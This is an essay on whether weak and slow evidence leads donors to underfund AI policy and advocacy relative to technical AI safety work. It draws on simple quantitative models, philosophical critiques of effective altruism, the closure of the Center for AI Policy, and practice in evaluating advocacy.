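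### One scale for technical and policy work

Donors who fund both fields would like to compare them. In principle, they could compare how much each person-year of work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Experts would estimate how much a project changes the chance that a law passes or that developers adopt a method, then multiply this by how much the law or method would reduce the risk.

Suppose a policy campaign takes 20 person-years and raises a law's chance of passing by 5 percentage points. If the law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points, the campaign reduces the risk by 0.01 points (0.05 × 0.2), or 0.0005 points per person-year. Suppose also that a technical team spends 10 person-years on a monitor and raises the chance that developers use such a monitor by 10 points. If using it would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, the team also reduces the risk by 0.01 points (0.10 × 0.1),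 but this is 0.001 points per person-year, so the technical project looks twice as good.

The inputs are too uncertain for that to show much. Suppose that for each of the four estimates, the top of the expert's 90% range is ten times the bottom. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the value), the technical project has only a 69% chance of being better. A tenfold range is also optimistic. *Writing Your Representatives* gave a 125-fold range for the cost of changing one vote in Congress, and that covers just one link.

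Experts would also disagree with each other, and the result could depend on how a donor combines their estimates. If three experts estimate a project's value at 0.01, 0.1 and 10 units, the median is 0.1, but the average is about 3.4, almost all of which comes from the highest estimate.

People often recommend one kind of work over others without making such estimates. For example, lgonza measures only how quickly ControlAI's outreach recruits politicians, but concludes that funding it is probably among the most cost-effective options for anyone worried about extinction.

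Technical and policy work are easier to compare when they aim at the same change in what developers do. A technical team can build a better monitor for AI agents inside a company, while a policy group can press for a rule that requires one. Both want more developers to run monitors that work, so a donor can compare how many developers each project adds per person-year without knowing how much risk a monitor prevents. If 10 person-years of technical work lead two more developers to use a good monitor, and 30 person-years of policy work lead nine more to do so, the policy work did better, at 0.3 developers per person-year against 0.2. But if legislators were willing to require monitors only because the technical team had shown that they work, the technical team shares the credit for some of those nine.

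## Do weak signals make governance less tractable, or only make it look so?

Donors have to estimate what a project achieves, and when the signals are weak they may mistake good policy work for bad and so underrate governance. But weak signals can also make the work itself worse, because people who can't tell what is working keep doing things that don't work. If that is why governance looks hard, donors are right to think it is hard. Some simple models with invented numbers help to separate these two effects.

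### What noise does to an estimate

Imagine a donor who believes that the projects in some field do 10 units of good on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The donor then sees a noisy measurement of one project. If everything follows a normal distribution, the best estimate of the project's value lies between the average and the measurement:

weight = 10² ÷ (10² + error²)

estimate = 10 + weight × (measurement − 10)

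A measurement with a standard error of 5 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a standard error of 20 gets a weight of 0.2.

| Measurement | Estimate if the error is 5 | Estimate if the error is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 14 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 |

In the noisy field, the donor gives a project much less credit for measuring well, as policy workers complain, but also much less blame for measuring badly. If the donor's starting beliefs are right, the average estimate is 10 in both fields, so noise makes projects look more alike without making the whole field look worse.

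Noise can still cost a field money if donors fund only outstanding projects. If a donor funds only projects with an estimated value above 20, about 13% qualify in the field with precise measurements and about 1% in the noisy one, although the projects are equally good. This happens because the donor can't tell which of the noisy field's projects are outstanding, not because the donor underrates the field. If the bar is 0, noise helps, and 99% of the noisy field's projects qualify, compared with 87% in the precisely measured field.

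Estimates become biased when donors start with the wrong average. If projects really average 10 but a donor believes the figure is 4, the donor's average estimate will be 8.8 with precise measurements and 5.2 with noisy ones. If the donor starts at 16, it will be 11.2 with precise measurements and 14.8 with noisy ones. Weak signals therefore leave most of a donor's initial error about policy work in place, whether the donor was too pessimistic or too optimistic.

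Donors can also go wrong by treating silence as failure. Suppose half of a group's projects succeed and are worth 20 each, the other half are worth nothing, and the donor hears about only 30% of the successes. A project the donor hears nothing about still has a 41% chance of having succeeded (0.35 ÷ 0.85). A donor who counts every silent project as zero will value the average project at 3 instead of 10. If the donor heard about 90% of the successes, the same mistake would only reduce the estimate to 9.

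This is a real danger for a group like CeSIA, which does most of its work in private. But privacy also hides meetings that go badly. A donor who hears only about successes and assumes the hidden projects went just as well would value the average project at 20, twice what it is worth.

### What poor feedback costs

Now take an organisation with two possible projects and two years. Each project is equally likely to be worth 20 units a year or nothing, and the organisation can run only one at a time. Without feedback it should expect 10 units a year, or 20 in all. If it learns after the first year whether its project works, it can keep a good one and replace a bad one:

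½ × (20 + 20) + ½ × (0 + 10) = 25

Feedback that is right only 60% of the time helps much less. After an encouraging sign, the project has a 60% chance of being good, so staying with it yields 12 units on average. After a discouraging sign, the organisation does better by switching, which yields 10 on average. The second year then averages 11 units, bringing the total to 21.

Because of poor feedback, this organisation gained only one of the five units it could have gained by learning. A donor is right to rate it below an otherwise identical organisation with perfect feedback.

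The loss from weak feedback grows when there is time for more rounds. Over ten years, with a new project always available, an organisation that learns every year whether its project works can expect about 180 units, compared with 100 if it gets no feedback. If each project has to run for five years before the organisation learns whether it works, the expected total is 125, even though the feedback is perfectly accurate.

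Higher stakes can make up for slow learning. In the two-year case, a policy group with no feedback would match the total of 25 if its good projects were worth 25 a year instead of 20. Over ten years, they would have to be worth 36 a year. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policies usually changed a lot when they changed at all, which makes large payoffs plausible. But nobody has shown that payoffs in AI governance are large enough to make up for slow learning.

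Better measurement would also make governance more tractable. If the group with 60% accurate feedback raised its accuracy to 80%, its expected total would rise from 21 to 23, so it should be willing to give up almost a tenth of its output to learn more about what works. On this model, randomising which politicians to brief first could be worthwhile even if it slowed a campaign slightly.

Weak signals can also make policy harder to change through their effect on politicians. Freiman (2025) argues in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that politicians who want re-election favour policies with highly visible benefits, because voters don't spend much time learning about politics. Americans notice what they pay for prescription drugs, but not the drugs that companies never develop because price controls have made research less profitable. Nobody can see a prevented AI catastrophe either,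 so a minister who works to prevent one may get little credit. That would make governance less tractable even if donors judged every project perfectly. Visible accidents may partly offset this effect by giving voters something to react to.

### Fast signals that track the wrong thing

Both of these models assume that the feedback is about the thing that matters. Often it is about a proxy. Suppose a team has ten candidate projects and picks the one that scores best. If the score measured true value perfectly, the chosen project would on average be 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. With an imperfect score, the gain shrinks in proportion to its correlation with true value (again assuming normal distributions):

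expected gain = correlation × 1.54

Testing ten candidates against a proxy with a correlation of 0.3 gives a gain of 0.46, which is less than the 0.56 from testing only two with a perfect measure. A team using the poor proxy could catch up by testing about 21 candidates, which may be easy if each test takes half an hour. But each extra candidate helps less than the last, and reaching 1.54 with that proxy would take millions of candidates.

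If a test's scores are negatively correlated with the outcome it is meant to predict, choosing the option with the best score makes that outcome worse, and faster testing does more harm. AuditBench's quick test for auditing tools had a milder version of this problem.

This doesn't favour either field in general, because nobody knows how closely the proxies in either one track risk reduction. The benefit of choosing well also depends on how much the projects differ in value. If policy projects vary three times as much in value as technical ones, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.1 with value in policy work is as useful for choosing projects as one that has a correlation of 0.3 in technical work.

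### Paying for what can be measured

Signals affect what people do as well as what they know, because donors and employers reward what they can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the standard economic account of this, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores might work harder at teaching the basic skills in the test but spend less time encouraging curiosity and clear writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test.

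In the simplest case there are two tasks. The employer can measure one perfectly and the other not at all, and the best bonus for the measured task is:

bonus = value of the measured task − value of the unmeasured task × effort lost

Here "value" is what a little more effort on the task is worth to the employer, and "effort lost" is how much the worker cuts back on the unmeasured task for each extra unit of effort on the measured one. Suppose a funder values an extra hour on public reports at 10 and an extra hour on private advice at 20. If each extra hour on reports takes half an hour from advice, the best bonus is 10 − 20 × 0.5 = 0, so the funder should pay nothing extra for reports, even though they are valuable and easy to count. If it takes more than half an hour from advice, the funder should discourage reports.

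This works only if people will give advice without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work up to a point, which seems reasonable for people who chose a policy job because they worry about AI. They also show that a fixed wage is best when the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one. They use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom penalise delay, although delays are common and easy to observe. A penalty might make the builder hurry and neglect the careful work that the owner can't specify in advance.

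A policy group's next grant usually depends on what its last one seems to have achieved. If donors reward visible outputs, groups will produce more of them and do less private work, even where the private work is better. Governance work then achieves less, and the poor results seem to confirm that it was never very tractable. Technical researchers face a similar temptation when a higher benchmark score is easier to publish than a better understanding of why a model failed.

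One remedy is to split the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should give one the most easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and give the other the remaining tasks and weaker incentives. A funder could renew a public campaign's grant according to its results and give a separate advisory group several years of fixed funding. The model also implies that employers should restrict their staff's other activities when performance is hard to measure, so the funder might ask the advisers to leave press work to others.

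The evidence in the 1991 paper comes from business. Electronics firms, for instance, were more likely to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents on commission when they found individual sales hard to measure. That fits the theory, but policy groups differ from firms in at least one way. A firm eventually finds out whether its customers are loyal, while a donor may never find out whether an adviser on a fixed grant gave good advice.

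### Does effective altruism neglect political change?

Critics of effective altruism made a similar complaint long before most donors had heard of AI governance. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a 2015 review of a book by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, Srinivasan doubted that his calculations could be applied to radical politics. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. Using the record of past students of her subject who had the same ambition, he put her chance of becoming an MP at one in thirty. He put the expected value of her trying at £8 million. Srinivasan asked how anyone could do the same for an anti-capitalist revolutionary, since this would mean assigning a value and a probability to an unrecognisably different world. She argued that the more political a problem is, the less such calculations add to common sense.

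She also complained that people could make the calculations give whatever answer they wanted, and her example was AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had estimated that the future might contain 10⁵² people, so even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction seemed to matter more than helping anyone alive. Some effective altruists were already giving money to reduce that risk, even though few things are harder to measure than such a reduction. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only value what they can measure. If they rate AI governance too low, a general dislike of weak signals probably isn't the whole reason.

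Srinivasan conceded that effective altruists could in principle support a revolution if it would do the most good. Berkey (2018), in *The institutional critique of effective altruism*, built a defence on this point, arguing that no version of the criticism is both plausible and inconsistent with the movement's core commitments. If political reform does more good than bed nets, effective altruists should already support it.

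Berkey's argument defends the principle, but people can still apply a sound principle badly. Crary (2024), another philosopher, accuses effective altruists of dismissing justice movements as "ineffective" without having the resources to make that judgement. If she is right, they are treating a lack of evidence as evidence of failure. But they may also be unable to show that these movements work, so her criticism is a reason to be less certain about the movements, not in itself a reason to fund them.

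Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, are broadly sympathetic to the movement and identify a more specific mistake. They say that charity evaluators divide a programme's past benefits by its cost and assume that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last. This works for bed nets, because each net protects somebody. It fails when benefits are "lumpy", arriving all at once when an effort becomes large enough. In their example, a farmer can't move a heavy rock alone, though two people could. If she concluded from one person's failure that labour was useless, she would never hire a second. They also mention footbinding in China, which had lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up.

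Laws are lumpy too, since a bill that falls one vote short changes as little as one that falls thirty short. In such cases, noise doesn't cause the donor's mistake. The donor correctly sees that the campaign has achieved nothing so far, but wrongly assumes that the next one will achieve nothing either.

Suppose a reform will take between one and ten campaigns, with each number equally likely. At the start, each campaign has a one in ten chance of being the one that succeeds. After five failures, the next has a one in five chance, and after nine, the next is certain to succeed. Failure is a reason for optimism here only because the example assumes that ten campaigns will be enough. A hopeless cause would also produce nine failures, and Côté and Steuwer acknowledge that there is no cheap and easy way to measure the cost-effectiveness of lumpy work.

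Freiman defends the movement with a story about a lake in which hundreds of children are drowning. A volunteer can help build a fence around the lake or work as a lifeguard. The fence would save more children, but whatever this volunteer does, it will have either too few builders or more than enough. As a lifeguard, the volunteer will certainly save several children. Freiman concludes that the volunteer should be a lifeguard, and that most people who want to help others should likewise give to effective charities rather than join a political movement.

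The conclusion follows if one more builder makes no difference, but volunteers in real campaigns rarely know that they make none. If the builder has a one in 50 chance of deciding whether the fence gets built, and the fence would save 500 children, the builder saves ten on average, which may well be more than the lifeguard does. Freiman accepts that political work is sometimes the best option. His argument is most persuasive for mass politics, where one person joins millions, and weaker for AI policy, where about three ControlAI staff briefed well over a hundred British politicians.

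He also suggests that donors fund lumpy projects through a dominant assurance contract. For example, each donor might pledge $5,000 to a campaign that needs $10 million. If the pledges reach $10 million, the campaign gets the money. If they don't, each donor gets the $5,000 back with a $200 bonus, which they can give to another charity. This protects donors from paying for half a campaign, but it requires someone to know that $10 million would be enough, and nobody in AI policy knows how much a campaign needs.

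Finally, Freiman puts the burden of proof on critics who prefer radical politics. He says that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, will save more than 200,000 lives with $2 billion in donations, and that these critics need to show that radical politics would have done more good. That is a fair demand when the alternative is bed nets, but it can't help a donor choose between a technical team and a policy group working on AI, because neither has a count of lives saved. A donor who asks for proof only from the policy group will end up choosing the technical team without any proof that it does more good.

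### Betting on rare successes

Some large donors have tried to avoid this bias towards what can be proved. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), described the funder's approach as "hits-based giving". It was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the rare successes were big enough. In his example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

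Karnofsky wrote that attempts to influence policy are "inherently hard to 'test'", and that a funder who insisted on strong evidence would mostly back ideas that others had already explored and funded. He also worried that his own staff would avoid good grants because they were hard to explain in public. So that staff wouldn't favor grants that were easy to explain, Open Philanthropy had them argue for a grant in an internal document first. Other staff wrote a public version only after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

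If policy work does consist of rare hits, most people who watch it will underrate it, even if they see every result clearly. Someone who sees the results of five grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 59% chance of seeing no successes (0.9⁵). Most observers would conclude that such grants achieve nothing. The rest would see at least one success in five and put the odds at 20% or more. The average estimate could be correct even though the typical one was far too low.

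Karnofsky supported his case with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation funded agricultural research that is widely thought to have started the Green Revolution, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill. His policy example was the American conservative legal movement, whose funders took large risks over a long period and, according to the political scientist Steven Teles, profoundly changed the legal profession. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that people may remember these cases because they succeeded. It argued that all of these philanthropists would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent in their fields before they made the gifts, so the successes didn't come from a huge pool. This weakens the objection a little, but it doesn't show how many other gifts by people on those lists achieved nothing.

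A funder who expects nine in ten grants to fail also has trouble noticing when that estimate is too optimistic. Ten failures in a row would happen 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if the estimate was correct, and 82% of the time if the real chance of success was only 2%. A funder who initially thought the two rates equally likely should be only about 70% sure of the lower one after ten failures, which could easily take ten years. Meanwhile, it depends on its staff's judgement. Karnofsky acknowledged that many of the people whose judgement he valued most were his friends, and that avoiding their ideas for the sake of objectivity would sacrifice too much. Hits-based giving can correct a donor who underrates policy work, but a donor who overrates it may continue to do so for a long time.

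### When would donors be underrating governance?

The amount by which donors underrate governance is the difference between what it achieves and what they think it achieves. This may be smaller than the gap they see between governance and technical work. In the two-year model, the organisation with perfect feedback was worth 25 and the one with poor feedback 21. If a donor rates them at 25 and 15, the donor sees a gap of 10. Poor feedback accounts for 4 of that, and the donor's mistake for the other 6. Better information about the weaker organisation would correct the donor's mistake, but the organisation would have to learn more from its own work to recover the 4.

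Donors might underrate governance because they started with too low an opinion of it and never got evidence good enough to change their minds, or because they counted hidden work as failed work. They might also expect a campaign's next year to be like its last when it was close to winning, or judge a field where successes are rare by a handful of cases. Such errors would lead donors to underrate governance overall only if they outweighed the errors that make policy work look better than it is, such as accepting a group's own account of its influence.

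The claim would be false if donors already allowed for all this and rated governance low because policy workers learn slowly and politicians gain little from preventing disasters that nobody sees. It would also be false if donors rated governance too highly. Noise makes bad policy groups as hard to identify as good ones, so a donor who admires the people involved may keep funding a group that a clear test would have shown to be ineffective.

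Donors can tell these cases apart by checking how their estimates change as evidence improves. Across all projects, better evidence should raise unbiased estimates about as much as it lowers them. If donors underrate governance because its signals are weak, their estimates of policy projects should tend to rise. The work on SB 1047 looked much better in 2026 than in 2024, but the environmentalists' victory on mining sites looked much worse in 2002 than in 1999, and the cases people remember are a poor sample. A funder could run a fairer test by estimating the value of every policy and technical grant when it makes them, recording those estimates, and asking someone else to estimate the value again five years later. The test would need many grants. If each had a 10% chance of success, 50 grants would produce five successes on average, but anything from one to nine would be unsurprising.

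## Have the weaker signals cost policy work money and people?

If donors underrate policy work because its results are hard to see, we would expect policy groups to have less money and fewer staff than their work deserves. Nobody knows how much it deserves, but we can look at how much the groups have and why funders refuse to give more.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same writer's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. By these estimates, non-technical staff grew fivefold while technical staff doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weak signals keep people out of policy.

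These figures are rough, because the writer made an "intuitive guess" for each organisation after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and output. Some of the growth may also come from a more complete list of organisations. The non-technical list is broad and includes 50 people at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK AI Security Institute and 15 at Open Philanthropy, which is a funder. Organisations classed as advocacy groups employ only 79 of the 489 people itemised, or 16%.

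For money, the most complete source is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform that publishes grant proposals. These are its estimates for the six funders it expects to give most in 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
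| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No estimate | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $64 million |

Giving by the 13 funders on the list totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though some money is counted twice because funders also give through one another. The list doesn't separate technical from policy grants.

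Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its total funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing in and supporting new people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects the total to pass $1 billion in 2026. These figures don't show how its policy grants changed, and its public database isn't a reliable way to find out, since Manifund found that it omits grants as large as $160 million. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, governance funding also rose sharply after ChatGPT's release.

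There is little sign that policy work as a whole has been short of people, and public funding figures don't show whether it has been short of money. There is a stronger case that policy advocacy has been short of both.

### Researchers and advocates

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws until it closed in 2025. That year its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, began a series of posts arguing that people worried about AI should spend less on governance research and more on advocacy.

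Green-Lowe counted the people doing research and advocacy on US policy, mainly from organisations' websites. He sorted them by job title, so a "fellow" or "policy analyst" was classed as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and left out government employees, technical researchers and most professors. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

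The ratio depends somewhat on whom he left out. Counting CAIP's own ten staff as advocates would lower it to 3.1, while counting the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, as researchers would raise it to 4.0. Researchers also do some advocacy themselves, but he calculated that the ratio would still be almost three to one if they spent a tenth of their time on it and were half as effective as professional advocates. He didn't publish the list because many of the organisations prefer a low profile, so outsiders can't easily check his classifications.

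Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can help a thousand builders a great deal, but two builders hardly need one. A simple version of his argument is:

output = advocates × (1 + *k* × researchers)

Here *k* is how much each researcher adds to every advocate's effectiveness. If *k* is 1%, 56 advocates and 202 researchers produce about 169 units. The same 258 people would produce about 320 if 179 of them were advocates. Whatever the value of *k*, the best split makes at least half of them advocates.

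In this model, research is useful only because it makes advocates more effective. But research can also show that a proposed law would do harm, in which case more advocates for it would make things worse. Some researchers also advise officials directly, as CSET's did when they testified to Congress. Green-Lowe's count is decent evidence that researchers outnumber advocates, but it doesn't show that legibility is the reason, or that advocates should outnumber researchers.

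*And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former CAIP staff member, attributes advocacy's small share of funding partly to how hard its results are to see. It says funders often favour organisations with immediate, concrete outputs, which disadvantages ambitious advocacy because its effects are slow and diffuse. The writer's best guess is that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to direct advocacy, or about $20 million a year out of $800 million. The range is wide (1% to 15%), partly because funders don't report all their political grants.

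The essay also says that major funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. A former academic can judge a paper in an afternoon but may not know whether a lobbyist's relationship with a committee's lawyer is useful. A funder could partly solve this by hiring people who have worked in Congress.

### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

In under two years, with about six staff on average, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, hosted 20 events and published 14 research papers. Its influence was harder to verify. Green-Lowe reported that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, but said that naming the offices would breach Washington's norms. None of the three bills passed. The former staff member wrote that "we don't really know" whether CAIP had made a difference.

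In 2024, several donors still wrote CAIP six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025, its funding fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders who had turned it down, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund. By May, CAIP had about $150,000 in reserve and was spending $133,000 a month. It shut down for lack of funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

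According to Green-Lowe, none of these funders gave him a specific criticism of CAIP's work. Some said they had better options or no longer saw politics as an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. The funders don't appear to have published their own accounts.

If this account is accurate, weak signals affected CAIP in both years. Donors who couldn't easily see what it had achieved relied on its reputation, which brought in money quickly in 2024 and put donors off in 2025. CAIP also had little public evidence to defend itself with.

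The former staff member offers a simpler explanation. People who knew the funders said that CAIP's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Longview Philanthropy's behaviour fits this explanation, because it turned CAIP down but says it supported US policy advocacy in 2025 because the area was underfunded.

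### Other reasons to avoid advocacy

American tax law gives donors a reason to prefer research even if they can judge advocacy well. CAIP was a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit that can campaign for particular laws and candidates. Donors can't deduct gifts to these groups, and many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to them at all. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* estimates that this makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to them. A charity that gives them too much can also lose its tax status. These limits could explain much of the funding gap between research and advocacy, but not a gap between technical research and policy research, since charities can fund both.

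Funders also worry about backlash. Bad research usually just wastes money, but bad advocacy can turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law that lasts for decades. A commenter who works in government relations recalled an effective effort to tie AI safety advocates to their funders in the press, which made federal policy work riskier for the reputations of prominent donors. If that put donors off, advocacy lost money because it was too visible. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund also said that it closed in August 2026 partly because of institutional friction over several kinds of grants, including policy-adjacent ones.

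This fear costs policy work more money when signals are weak, because a donor who can't tell careful advocates from careless ones may turn down both instead of only the careless ones.

Others may have doubted CAIP's proposals. Its model law would have let a government office block a new AI system if the required safety audit seemed inadequate. Someone who thought this was premature could believe in advocacy and still refuse to fund CAIP.

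One commenter suggested that many big funders avoid groups that might slow AI companies down because the funders have investments in those companies, or close ties to people who do. The commenter wasn't confident that this had affected CAIP. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, because he invested early in Anthropic and has still funded CAIP and other groups that want to slow AI down. Later, in October 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would by default donate its stakes in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy funding would stay independent of those companies.

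Suitable people are also scarce. CAIP began in 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Even in 2024, Green-Lowe needed about 80 hours to recruit each new employee, but only one hour to raise the money for a year of that person's salary. The former staff member counted more than ten programmes that train AI safety researchers and none that trains people to go directly into advocacy. Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider funding an advocacy programme, so there may be none partly because few good applications were made.

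Three comparisons could help separate these explanations, though nobody seems to have made them. If the law is the main obstacle, we would expect donors who don't care about tax deductions to give a larger share to advocacy. If the main obstacle is fear of backlash, we would expect funders to hesitate even over advocates with excellent records. If it is legibility, groups that can document their influence should raise money much more easily than equally good groups that can't. CAIP's closure is a single case with several plausible causes, so it can't show how much legibility matters in general.

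### Visible work within policy

Segerie, CeSIA's co-founder, thinks the field probably invests too much in intellectual work, such as reports and essays, and too little in private advice and communication. He makes an exception for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. If he is right, favoring work that is easy to see and assess distorts choices within policy work as well as between policy and technical work.

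His evidence is mostly about attention. He complains that the field's podcasts overwhelmingly feature researchers and intellectuals, and says that someone who could get a useful newsletter to ten times as many readers would never be invited onto the best-known podcast. When CeSIA studied its own LinkedIn posts, it found that most likes came from people already in the field and that only direct messages had reached policymakers. He advises groups to publish enough to earn a good reputation, then stop.

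Podcast guests and LinkedIn likes don't show how funding is distributed, and Segerie runs a group that does most of its work privately. But he and Green-Lowe both want people to do less research and talk to officials more, even though Green-Lowe ran a very public campaign and thinks AI safety groups are wrong to keep a low profile.

Their agreement also suggests that visibility alone doesn't explain what gets funded. CAIP's congressional briefings and press coverage were at least as visible as a think tank's reports. But a report has a named author and an argument that a funder can read and assess, while a briefing's value depends on what someone in the audience does later.

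The same preference may have led technical researchers and their funders towards work they could measure. In *A genealogy of AI safety*, work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of the field's recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. But much of this shift would probably have happened anyway, because researchers in 2005 had no capable language models to experiment on.

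### How funders cope

In a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on why advocacy is so hard to evaluate, Teles and Schmitt advise funders to support many organisations and strategies, accept that most of the grants will seem wasted, and judge the whole portfolio over the longest period they can. Judging the whole portfolio helps a funder learn whether its general approach works, but it doesn't show which groups to keep funding.

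Teles and Schmitt recommend that funders judge organisations first and campaigns second. A funder should ask whether a group notices political changes early, attracts good people and changes its tactics when they stop working. The funder's staff should follow politics closely enough to judge this themselves, and find out which groups policymakers and other advocates take seriously. They warn that competitors for the same money may judge a group too harshly and its friends too generously. CAIP's experience shows another danger. A group that loses funding because of what unnamed third parties said about it can't respond to the criticism or learn from it.

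The Stanford Social Innovation Review published replies from professional evaluators in May 2011. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute pointed out that evaluators had methods other than randomised trials. They could help advocates set out a theory of change and later find out which of its assumptions were wrong. He conceded that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can help people learn and improve. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer complained that the article had ignored a decade of new methods. Lisa Ranghelli described studies in 13 American states that judged sets of organisations over five years and checked their claims with policymakers and peers.

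Teles and Schmitt replied that some of these methods only looked rigorous. One guide listed 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts, and evaluators could choose any of them to build a "logic model". Teles and Schmitt argued that evaluators who did this were still relying on judgement and should admit it. They also thought the new methods paid too little attention to opponents.

They are right that a diagram can hide the fact that someone is guessing. But a written theory has an advantage over unaided judgement because people can look back at it, as they can at a recorded forecast, and find out that they were wrong.

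Years later, in an interview with the consultancy Firetail, *A shield not a sword*, Teles said he had wanted to help people "push back against nonsense", such as demands to prove in advance that a campaign would work. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day, and thought people almost always read too much into political victories. He still favoured measurement that helps a group improve, but worried that it turns into an audit once donors look at it. Schmitt thought evaluators had absorbed many of the article's lessons. He advised them to investigate what they don't know, which might be a deeper question than whether a grant was good.

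Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains how it chooses grants for its Emerging Challenges Fund, which has supported both policy and research groups. Longview's investigations focus on how much a project would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. Longview also tells donors that they needn't look into each group's budget, track record and chances of getting the money elsewhere. Those chances bear on the counterfactual effect of the grant, which is often easier to judge than that of the group's work. Longview is now closing the fund, according to Manifund.

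SFF, which Tallinn funds, formed a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026 to advise on grants whose benefits and harms people dispute. SFF's staff asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a non-binding positive or negative opinion of each, or abstain. The panel is a more formal way of asking a group's peers about its work, and it may share the weakness that Teles and Schmitt described. One of the four members that SFF has named is the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm has received money from SFF.
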